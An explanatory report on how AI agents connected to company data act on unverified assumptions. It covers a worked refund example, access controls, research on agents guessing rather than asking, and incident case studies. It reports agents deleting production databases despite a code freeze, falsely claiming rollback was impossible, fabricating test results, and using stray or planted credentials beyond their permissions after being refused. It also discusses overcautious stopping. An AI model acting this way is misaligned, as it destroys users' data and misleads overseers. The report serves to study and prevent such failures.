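# How AI agents with access to company data act on unverified assumptions, and how access limits and data boundaries contain them

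## How AI agents work with company data

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a customer lookup or a refund. Companies connect agents to customer records, accounts and internal documents so that staff can ask for a figure or a correction in ordinary language, without opening those systems themselves. People often leave out details such as which customer, which quarter or whose approval, because a colleague would know them or ask. An agent often assumes the missing details and continues without asking.

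The model has no direct hold on any company system. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, describes a round trip between the model and ordinary program code:

1. The code sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with a description of the inputs each one takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool and a value for each input.
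3. The code runs the tool and sends the output back.
4. The model reads the output and either requests another tool or writes its final answer.

The code around the model is called the harness, a term that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses. The harness runs the company's own tools, so the company can add a check between the model's request and its execution. The model receives only a tool's description and output, not its code. If a customer search returns the first match and drops the rest, the output may not show that there were other matches.

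Companies typically connect agents to the customer database, the finance system, the document store and email. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives account lookups and refunds as examples of tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent with access to financial systems, email and contracts. Office work like this is still the smaller part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, half of the tool calls were for software engineering, while back-office automation, sales and customer management, and finance together made up about 17%.

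Reading and writing company data carry different risks. When an agent only reads, the data stays unchanged and a person may still catch a wrong answer, whereas writing changes a record or sends something out. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that a user can discard a chatbot's bad advice, but a deleted record or a committed payment persists whatever the agent does next. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible, but the share is likely to be higher for an agent whose job is to make payments.

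The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. By default, software treats an unmarked tool as one that can change data and may destroy it. These labels are only hints, and under the standard, software should treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Reading data can also cause harm, because an agent may later include what it read in an email, and a wrong revenue figure can influence a decision even if no record changes.

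### One refund, step by step

In this invented example, a wholesaler sells catering supplies to 200,000 customers. Its agent needs to read the finance system to report revenue to managers, and write to it to issue refunds. The agent can also search customer records, open files in the document store and send email. On a Wednesday, a member of the service team types, "Refund Northgate Catering for the damaged delivery last week."

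1. The agent searches for the customer and gets one account, in Leeds. It must assume that this is the right Northgate. The search tool returns only the first match, and a second Northgate Catering, in York, has also reported breakages.
2. It lists the account's orders and finds two deliveries, one from the previous Friday and one from Monday. It must assume that "last week" means the calendar week, which leaves only Friday's delivery, and not the past seven days, which would include both.
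3. It looks up the damage to Friday's delivery. The driver's note records 3 broken cases out of 12, while an email from the customer calls the whole delivery unusable. It must assume that one of them is right.
4. It works out the amount. A case costs £150 before tax, and tax adds 20%. It must assume that a refund includes the tax, or that it does not. Three cases come to £450 or £540, and twelve to £1,800 or £2,160.
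5. It calls the refund tool. A policy in the document store requires a manager's approval above £500, but the tool accepts any amount. For a larger refund the agent must assume that the employee's request is approval enough.
6. It emails the customer and reports that the refund is done.

Depending on the choices along the way, the company pays between £450 and £2,160 for this delivery, possibly to the wrong customer. No step fails, so a wrong payment would be a silent error, which is a wrong result that looks plausible and produces no error message.

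The assumptions also depend on one another. If the agent trusts the driver's note, the tax question alone determines whether the refund needs a manager. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how an unchecked guess at an early step becomes the basis for every later one. They add that the agent typically proceeds without recording what it did not know, so nobody has a chance to step in. Agents guess instead of asking largely because of how developers train and score them.

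### Four kinds of assumption

The agent makes four kinds of guesses in this refund: what a term means, which record is meant, which source to believe, and what it is allowed to do. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) instead classifies errors by where they appear in the agent's action: the wrong tool, the wrong input value, or an arbitrary choice among several possible readings of a request. That suits a program that inspects tool calls. For a company setting up an agent, it is more useful to classify guesses by what would settle them, because definitions, lookups, rankings of sources and rules about authority come from different people.

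A term is ambiguous when two calculations fit the same words. "Revenue last quarter" can mean invoices sent or payments received, before or after refunds, and each version is a valid query. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives an example from a film-rental database. One film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00 per day, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. Four models, asked for "the average rental price per day", all averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned the ambiguity, and only one of those also gave the other calculation.

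A request can also match more than one record. In an example from *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent is told to cancel a flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search displays one reservation but reports a total of two. If the agent cancels the one displayed, it may cancel a different Sophia Silva's reservation. The wholesaler's search tool is worse because it reports no total.

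An agent has to guess which source to use when two sources disagree or one is out of date. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, gives the example of an agent that counts the accounts linked to a suspect account and saves the answer. Days later, a correction changes the underlying data, and the saved count then goes into a fraud report. The count matched the data the agent read, but reusing it without a fresh check assumes that the data hasn't changed. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, treats it as a failure in its own right when an agent accepts a stale record or partial summary that it could have checked against the source records.

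An agent's tools may let it do things it has no permission to do. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an ABC News report from August about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. The wholesaler's agent would be making a similar assumption if it took the refund tool's acceptance of £2,160 as permission to pay that amount.

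### What makes an assumption unverified

An unverified assumption is a claim that an action depends on and that the agent has neither checked in the data nor confirmed with a person. Zhao and colleagues formally define what it means to check a claim against the data. The evidence, σ, is the set of states the records could be in, given what the tools have returned so far, and φ is the set of states in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if it is true in every state in σ (σ ⊆ φ), refuted if it is true in none of them, and open otherwise.

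The wholesaler's first search doesn't show whether there are one or two customers called Northgate Catering, because the search tool returns the same single record either way. An unverified assumption can still be true. If the York business had never existed, the agent would be correct in assuming that the name fits only one customer, but the search would not have confirmed it.

An agent can also check a statement and still be wrong about the world, because the record itself is wrong. Suppose the driver miscounts four broken cases as three, and the agent reads his note and refunds three. The refund is one case short, even though the agent verified everything the note could show. As Zhang puts it, database answers are "true of the database, not the world". Empty results are especially easy to misread. "No complaint on file" may mean that nobody complained, or that complaints arrive by telephone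 and nobody logs them. More careful checking by the agent won't correct a bad record. Whoever keeps the records has to do that.

An agent that asked about every open point would be useless, so it sometimes has to rely on a reasonable default. Zhao and colleagues let an agent rely on a claim if it sees that the claim holds, if the user answers a question about it, or if the agent discloses it while the user can still undo the action. A draft revenue report that opens with "invoices sent, net of refunds" meets the last condition, since the manager can object before the figure goes any further. Disclosing an assumption only after an irreversible bank transfer would not meet it.

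Making an action reversible does not ensure that a model will tell the user about any doubt. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 older models, the models that had been holding back acted more often. Twelve of the 13 acted when the search counted a second matching record, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### Access control

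Rules about who may see or change company data existed before AI agents, and the same terms apply to agents. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, usually with a credential such as a password or a digital key. Authorisation determines whether that person or program may do what it requested. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "service clerk", that administrators give to everyone in the same job. The scope of a credential is the set of actions and data it permits. A service account is a login for a program rather than a person. Row-level security is a database rule that limits which rows each user can see.

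At the wholesaler, the agent signs in to the finance system through a service account that can read all invoices and create refunds. A sales representative for the north who signs in with their own account sees only northern customers, because row-level security filters out the rest. If the same representative asks the agent a question, the database applies the service account's rights, so the answer may include southern customers. The usual fix is delegated access, in which the agent works within the rights of the person it is serving. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a similar example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, and states that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

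An action can be permitted and still be wrong. A £450 refund to the wrong Northgate passes every one of these checks because the login is genuine, the scope covers refunds and the amount is under the limit. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) separates whether an action obeys the rules, which has a clear yes or no answer, from whether it does what the user wanted, which a system can only estimate. The paper recommends reporting the two separately, because the single word "verified" hides the uncertainty in the estimate.

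### Fewer wrong guesses, and less harm from each

A company can try to make an agent's wrong guesses rarer, or it can limit the harm they do. Zhang divides the work between better models, which make a correct interpretation more likely, and checks in the surrounding system, which limit the consequences of a wrong one. Clear definitions and better lookups also help prevent wrong guesses, while narrow permissions, payment limits and human approvals mostly limit the harm.

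*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why security engineers do not rely on the model alone. If a model refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails, so engineers also want fixed rules outside the model. Even without an attacker, an agent that handles enough requests will take some forbidden actions by mistake.

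Suppose the wholesaler's agent issues 1,000 refunds a month and sends 2% of them, or 20, to the wrong customer. A better customer lookup might halve that to ten, but wouldn't limit the size of each refund. If the harness enforces a £500 limit on every refund, the agent still makes all 20 errors, but they can't total more than £10,000 a month. The company can use both measures for refunds. Limits are less useful for the revenue reports, because the agent needs only read access to produce a wrong figure, and a payment cap doesn't apply to a number in a board paper. Most of the protection there has to come from making sure the agent interprets "revenue" correctly.

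## Why agents guess instead of asking

The clerk who requested the Northgate refund could have told the agent which delivery to refund, if the agent had asked. A question like this, asked before the agent acts, is a clarification. An agent can also abstain, which means declining to act or answer because the available information is insufficient. Models clarify and abstain less often than they should, partly because it is rarely clear from a request what information is missing, and partly because developers reward models for answering. Some models go ahead even after they notice a problem, and agents in teams check less than an agent working alone.

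### A request rarely shows what it leaves out

The Northgate request looks complete and no step of the refund fails, so nothing prompts the agent to look for missing details.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether models notice when a question lacks details they need. Each of its 210 questions described an obscure subject using only features it shares with a better-known one. The agent could search the web, give its answer, or question a simulated user, who had the details that separate the two subjects and replied "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The best of 17 models, GPT-5, answered 13.73% of the questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details at the start, the best result was 71.50%, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than weak reasoning.

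Web search helped little, because the web doesn't record what a user forgot to mention. OpenAI's o3 model got 5.18% right from memory and 8.81% with search. Models also used few of their chances to ask. GPT-5 had up to 20 rounds available but asked fewer than two questions per task on average. When the researchers made it ask eight before answering, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4, which tended to choose the wrong candidate even after asking, improved only modestly.

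These were 2025 models, and the researchers revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. The scores therefore show how models handle missing information, but not how often office requests leave it out.

### Scoring makes a guess the better bet

Developers train models to do well on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring makes guessing the best strategy. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer, an "I don't know" and a request for clarification all earn 0. Even a guess that is probably wrong therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

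Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it scores better by abstaining.

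The argument shows what a test-taker should do under these rules, but not that the rules made today's models guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause the errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, also attributes the errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word.

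A more serious limit for company agents is that the theory covers wrong facts, not misread requests. Kalai and colleagues say their definition of an error excludes cases such as a user asking about phones, meaning landlines, and getting an answer about mobiles. The incentive to guess probably still applies, since a benchmark that gives no credit for clarifying questions discourages them whether the agent is unsure of a fact or of what the user meant. Results over time fit this explanation. Over 15 months, scores on BrowseComp, a web-search test with complete questions, rose from 10% to 70%, while Deng and colleagues found almost no improvement on their ambiguous questions.

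### Noticing a doubt and acting anyway

A model may be able to recognise an ambiguity and still not mention it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of them. But when asked to answer the questions, the same models typically did so more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

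Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages improved the answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. This is a bad sign for agents that read company documents before they act, because an agent can't tell from a passage about one *Annie* film which film the user meant.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The models were mostly worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their apparent ability to spot ambiguity came from being too ready to call any question ambiguous. The answering task also instructed them to answer. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, released in 2025.

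Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found a similar gap for risky actions. They collected 328 records of agents doing something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered, and tested models on each record in three ways:

- Given a short description of the situation and the action, the models called it risky more than 98% of the time.
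- Given the full record of what the agent did, they recognised the risk in 60–88% of cases.
- Placed in the same situation just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 5–26% of cases.

The last figure is low partly because every case came from a run in which an agent had already gone wrong. Still, the same models could identify most of these risks when they were judging actions rather than taking them. Tang and colleagues therefore had a second copy of the model review each proposed action. Claude 3.5 acted safely in 18.3% of cases by default, 55.2% with safety instructions and 79.6% with the reviewer.

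### Agents in teams check less

Dividing a task among several agents, as some companies do, can reduce checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

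With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Teams less often tested the finished program, found the missed patients or tried to fix the problem, even though any of their nine agents could have done so. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

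On a second task, building a news recommender, teams again checked less, but the reduced checking explained less of the gap. That gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help on either task. The most reliable remedy was making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and having the manager write down the safety requirements. The study covers only Claude models writing software and business proposals. A company that gives customer searches to one agent and payments to another could face the same problem, because neither agent is responsible for confirming that the refund belongs to that customer.

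### How often newer models stop or ask

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out. The other is almost identical, except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail or two records that disagree. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the first task and refuses or asks on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

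Among 17 models available by May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6% of the safe tasks and stopped on 59.1% of the others. They did best when they lacked a tool for the job (67% of pairs right) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). On ambiguous requests, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got a third of the pairs right, and Opus 4.7 got half.

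Many failures happened after the agent had received information that should have stopped it. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, it had already appeared in a tool result. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that a tool they needed for verification was missing.

Newer models are not always better at stopping. Across recent generations, Claude models improved at it by 13 points and Gemini models by 22, while the GPT-5 series and DeepSeek got better at acting but worse at stopping. Greater general ability therefore doesn't reduce guessing by itself, but the gains at Anthropic and Google suggest that developers can reduce it.

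*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent behaves the same way each time. According to *TRACE* (2026), which describes an agent tested on it, the benchmark simulates a driver talking to an in-car assistant that has 58 tools and must follow 19 policies. In the ambiguous tasks, the agent should ask the driver only when it can't work out the answer from the available data. GPT-5 solved 68% of these tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 36% all three times. The CAR-bench website reports 70% and 46% for the best model. The success rate across all three attempts is the better guide for a company, because an agent that handles refunds all day has to get the same kind of case right every time.

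### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the chance of an error times its cost is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose a wrong refund costs a retailer $400 and answering a question takes $3 worth of an employee's time. If the agent has a 6% chance of choosing the wrong account, acting without asking loses $24 on average, so it should ask. At 0.5%, the average loss is $2, so it should go ahead. The break-even point is 3/400, or 0.75%, so the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.25% sure.

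Compared with asking, a correct guess saves the retailer $3, while a wrong one costs it an extra $397. On the scale that Kalai and colleagues propose, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong refund should therefore lose about 132 points. Most of the benchmarks they reviewed deduct nothing for a wrong answer.

This simple rule assumes that the answer will remove all doubt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version from decision theory:

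1. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility θ a probability b(θ).
2. It calculates the expected value of the best action it could take now, V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ)U(θ, a), where U(θ, a) is the value of action a if the user wants θ.
3. For each question q, it predicts the possible answers y, updates its probabilities to b_y after each one, and finds the best action again.
4. The question is worth VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q)V(b_y) − V(b). The agent asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting its cost, provided that this is above zero.

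In the refund example, the best action without asking has an expected value of −$24. A decisive answer raises that to zero, so the question is worth $24. "Shall I go ahead?" is worth much less, because a busy employee will usually say yes. If it catches only one error in ten, it is worth $2.40, which is less than it costs to ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a question has no information value because the answer cannot change what the agent believes, what it may do or which action is best.

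*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask a clarifying question when their best available action risks a large loss. Models don't seem to adjust for risk this way. The models that Liu and colleagues tested stopped 57.2% of the time when the task would change data and 58.6% when it would only produce a report, counting only pairs in which they had handled the safe task correctly.

The rule fails when the agent misjudges its chance of error. On InteractComp, GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 69 percentage points on average. If the refund agent estimates its risk of error at 0.5% when it is really 6%, it never asks. Over 1,000 such refunds, it makes 60 errors costing $24,000, whereas asking every time would have cost $3,000.

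The calculation also goes wrong when the harm falls on someone else. The $400 covers only the retailer's loss. Suppose the agent's email also shows the wrong recipient another customer's address and orders, which does that customer $600 of harm. Even at a 0.5% chance of error, the expected loss is now $5, so the agent should ask. The employee has little reason to count that $600, just as the gym user in the Australian example had little reason to count the other customer's place on the waiting list. Some harms have no sensible price, and for those a fixed approval requirement is safer than a calculation.

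### How an agent estimates its own doubt

An agent needs a way to measure its uncertainty before it can apply any of these rules. One method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, and another runs the same step several times and compares the results. A third trains a separate program on past runs that people have labelled. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that providers of commercial models often don't expose these probabilities, that repeated runs multiply the cost, and that labelled runs are often unavailable. The remaining option is to have the model state its uncertainty with each action, although models tend to be overconfident.

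A single confidence score can hide why an agent is unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because hundreds of shirts are similar or because the user gave no size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev therefore has the model output two scores, one for its confidence in the action and one for how incomplete the request is. The agent asks a question when the second score passes a threshold.

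He tested this with five models on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details. He scored the models on F1, a measure that falls if an agent asks needlessly or fails to ask when it should. The two-number method scored 73% higher on average than using a single confidence figure, and 36% higher than a version that also kept its earlier confidence figures in view.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instead bases the decision on how many different answers a model can support. The model abstains if there are none, answers if there is one, and asks if there are several. The weakness for company data is that the count includes only the readings the model can find. An agent whose search returns only one match for "Northgate" will go ahead without asking, even if there are others.

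Dong and colleagues tested their value calculation on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives was a fixed confidence threshold, which needs retuning whenever the stakes change. If asking a question costs $3, the right threshold is 99.25% when a mistake costs $400 and 85% when it costs $20.

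### The cost of too many questions

People often complain that using an agent that keeps asking questions is no better than doing the job themselves. There is evidence that more questions do not always help. In InteractComp, GPT-4o-mini used 74% of its rounds to ask questions, far more than any other model, but got only 7% of the answers right. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small questioning model to an agent handling simulated retail and airline requests. Without special training, the questioning model stepped in about four times per task, and the agent's success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After the researchers trained it with a reward for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable, it stepped in about once per task, and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8%.

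Caution can also stop an agent from doing its job. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in AgentAbstain that was better at stopping than at acting. It acted correctly on 76.5% of the tasks it should have carried out, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The cost of a question also depends on how many others are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who oversees several agents. Each agent can search the records for the missing detail, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task. If the records contain the detail with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

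pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. At some point, asking is better than searching again. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking sooner, since it can do that work while it waits. An agent can't tell from its own task alone whether its question should come before other agents' questions, so Wang and colleagues propose a central scheduler. In 864 simulated cases, the scheduler's average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. The simulations assumed that the probabilities were known and that people always answered correctly.

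Asking only about risky refunds can cost less than always asking or never asking. Suppose that 100 of the retailer's 1,000 monthly refunds carry a 6% chance of error and the other 900 carry 0.5%. Never asking costs $4,200 a month in expected losses, and asking about every refund costs $3,000 in employees' time. Asking only about the risky 100 costs $300 in employees' time and leaves $1,800 in expected losses, for a total of $2,100. This works only if the agent can tell which refunds are risky. If it can't, the average chance of error is 1.05%, which is above the break-even point of 0.75%, so the agent should ask about every refund until better definitions and lookups bring the average below that point.

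## Reported failures and what caused them

A wrong guess does more damage when an agent has the permissions to act on it. Companies have lost databases and exposed confidential emails this way with no attacker involved. These failures have different causes, though news reports often blame the AI's judgement for all of them. In a model error, the agent does something that a careful employee with the same information would not do. Excessive access means the agent has permissions its task does not need. An ordinary software fault is a bug in the code around the model, and it has the same effect regardless of the model's output.

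Four questions help separate these causes: what did the agent assume or leave unchecked, what could have checked it, which permission allowed the mistake to cause harm, and what did the company change afterwards?

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor and the founder of SaaStr, built an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosted the app's database. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts, according to an interview quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

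The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work, but he recovered the data, according to Fortune (2025). Trying the rollback would have shown whether it worked. The agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms.

Ignoring the freeze was a model error, but the agent also had access it didn't need. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". Production is the live system, and development is the workspace for building it. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the platform did not block changes to live data. Replit later began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its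 rollback system and added a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change the live app.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, an interruption reportedly lasting 13 hours hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*). According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. If so, the agent failed to check whether doing so would interrupt the service.

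Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that it affected one service in one of 39 regions. Major changes normally need approval from several people. According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, Kiro could make the change without that approval because it had inherited its supervising engineer's permissions, which were broader than intended. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

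This is the clearest permission fault among these incidents, because an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. The two explanations are compatible, since the role's permissions allowed the deletion and the agent chose to attempt it. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the permissions.

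### Microsoft 365 Copilot, January 2026

Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that keeps them away from Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In early 2026, Copilot picked up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite this policy. Microsoft's advisory, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), attributed this to a "code issue". Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft acknowledged it on 3 February. A test with one labelled email in each folder would probably have found it sooner.

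This was an ordinary software fault. The code that should have kept the emails from Copilot failed, and a more careful model would not have helped. The fault mattered because Copilot had permission to read the user's mailbox, but that permission also limited the harm. Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because the emails were the user's own. Microsoft fixed the problem with a configuration update.

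Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with an advisory saying that Copilot picked up emails despite their labels. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the bug led to privacy breaches. But Microsoft's account supports a narrower description, that Copilot showed users their own confidential emails when company policy prohibited it.

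### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The founder describes what happened next in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent's credentials did not match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway.
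2. It looked for an access token, a digital key to Railway's systems, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes.
3. It sent a single delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.
4. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command removed them too.

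The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not verified this. It could have checked by looking up which environment used the volume or by asking Crane. The model error was serious, since nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But a token limited to domains would not have allowed the deletion.

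Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating them "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway's website already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them. After the incident, the company applied the same delay to deletion commands sent by programs and delayed the deletion of backups.

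Agents have also used stray credentials in controlled tests. For *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's login in a database table and gave agents accounts with narrow permissions. The agents used the login in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but few of them ever saw it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20, mostly after the database had refused a request from the model's own account. The researchers tested small models that run on local hardware, so the figures may not apply to the larger models that companies usually deploy.

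### Other cases from 2026

Out-of-date information caused a similar loss in February. At DataTalks.Club, a coding agent was moving cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes them according to a file listing what exists. The file was stale, and the agent ran the command to destroy everything in it. Kaya and colleagues report that this deleted the production database and its automatic backups, and that the data was recovered a day later from a copy held by Amazon's support team. They point out that at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer it could not reach.

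Newer models have made the same kind of mistake. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. Antipov also blames the unlimited rights the developer had given the agent. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's next season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server.

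Agents can also expose data. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that Glow, a security company, found that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 firms in public code repositories. Some of them showed customer records. Glow counted images, so its figure doesn't show how often an agent leaks one.

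The four incidents with the fullest accounts compare as follows.

| Incident | Left unchecked | Possible check | Permission behind the harm | Change afterwards | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Whether changes were allowed; whether rollback worked | Enforced freeze; trying the rollback | Development agent could change live data | Separate databases, better rollback, planning-only mode | Model error and excessive access |
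| Kiro | Whether deletion would interrupt the service | Second person's approval | Engineer's over-broad role | Mandatory peer review | Excessive access; model's part disputed |
| Copilot | Confidential labels in two folders | Test email in each folder | Access to the user's mailbox | Configuration update | Software fault |
| PocketOS | Which environment used the volume | Lookup or question | Account-wide token | 48-hour delay on deletions | Model error and excessive access |

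### How often agents cause harm

Nobody has a reliable rate for these failures. Calculating one requires the number of failures and the number of agents or tasks, and public sources include only some of the failures.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count, drawn from 487 public reports from 2022 to September 2026. Ninety-two of these involved no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. These totals include robots and other machines that do not use generative AI. Among generative systems that took the harmful step themselves, 38 reports involved no attacker, and 34 of those involved real harm. The registry has no figure for how many agents companies run, so these counts cannot show how often agents fail. The researchers disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could influence what they collected and how they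 classified it.

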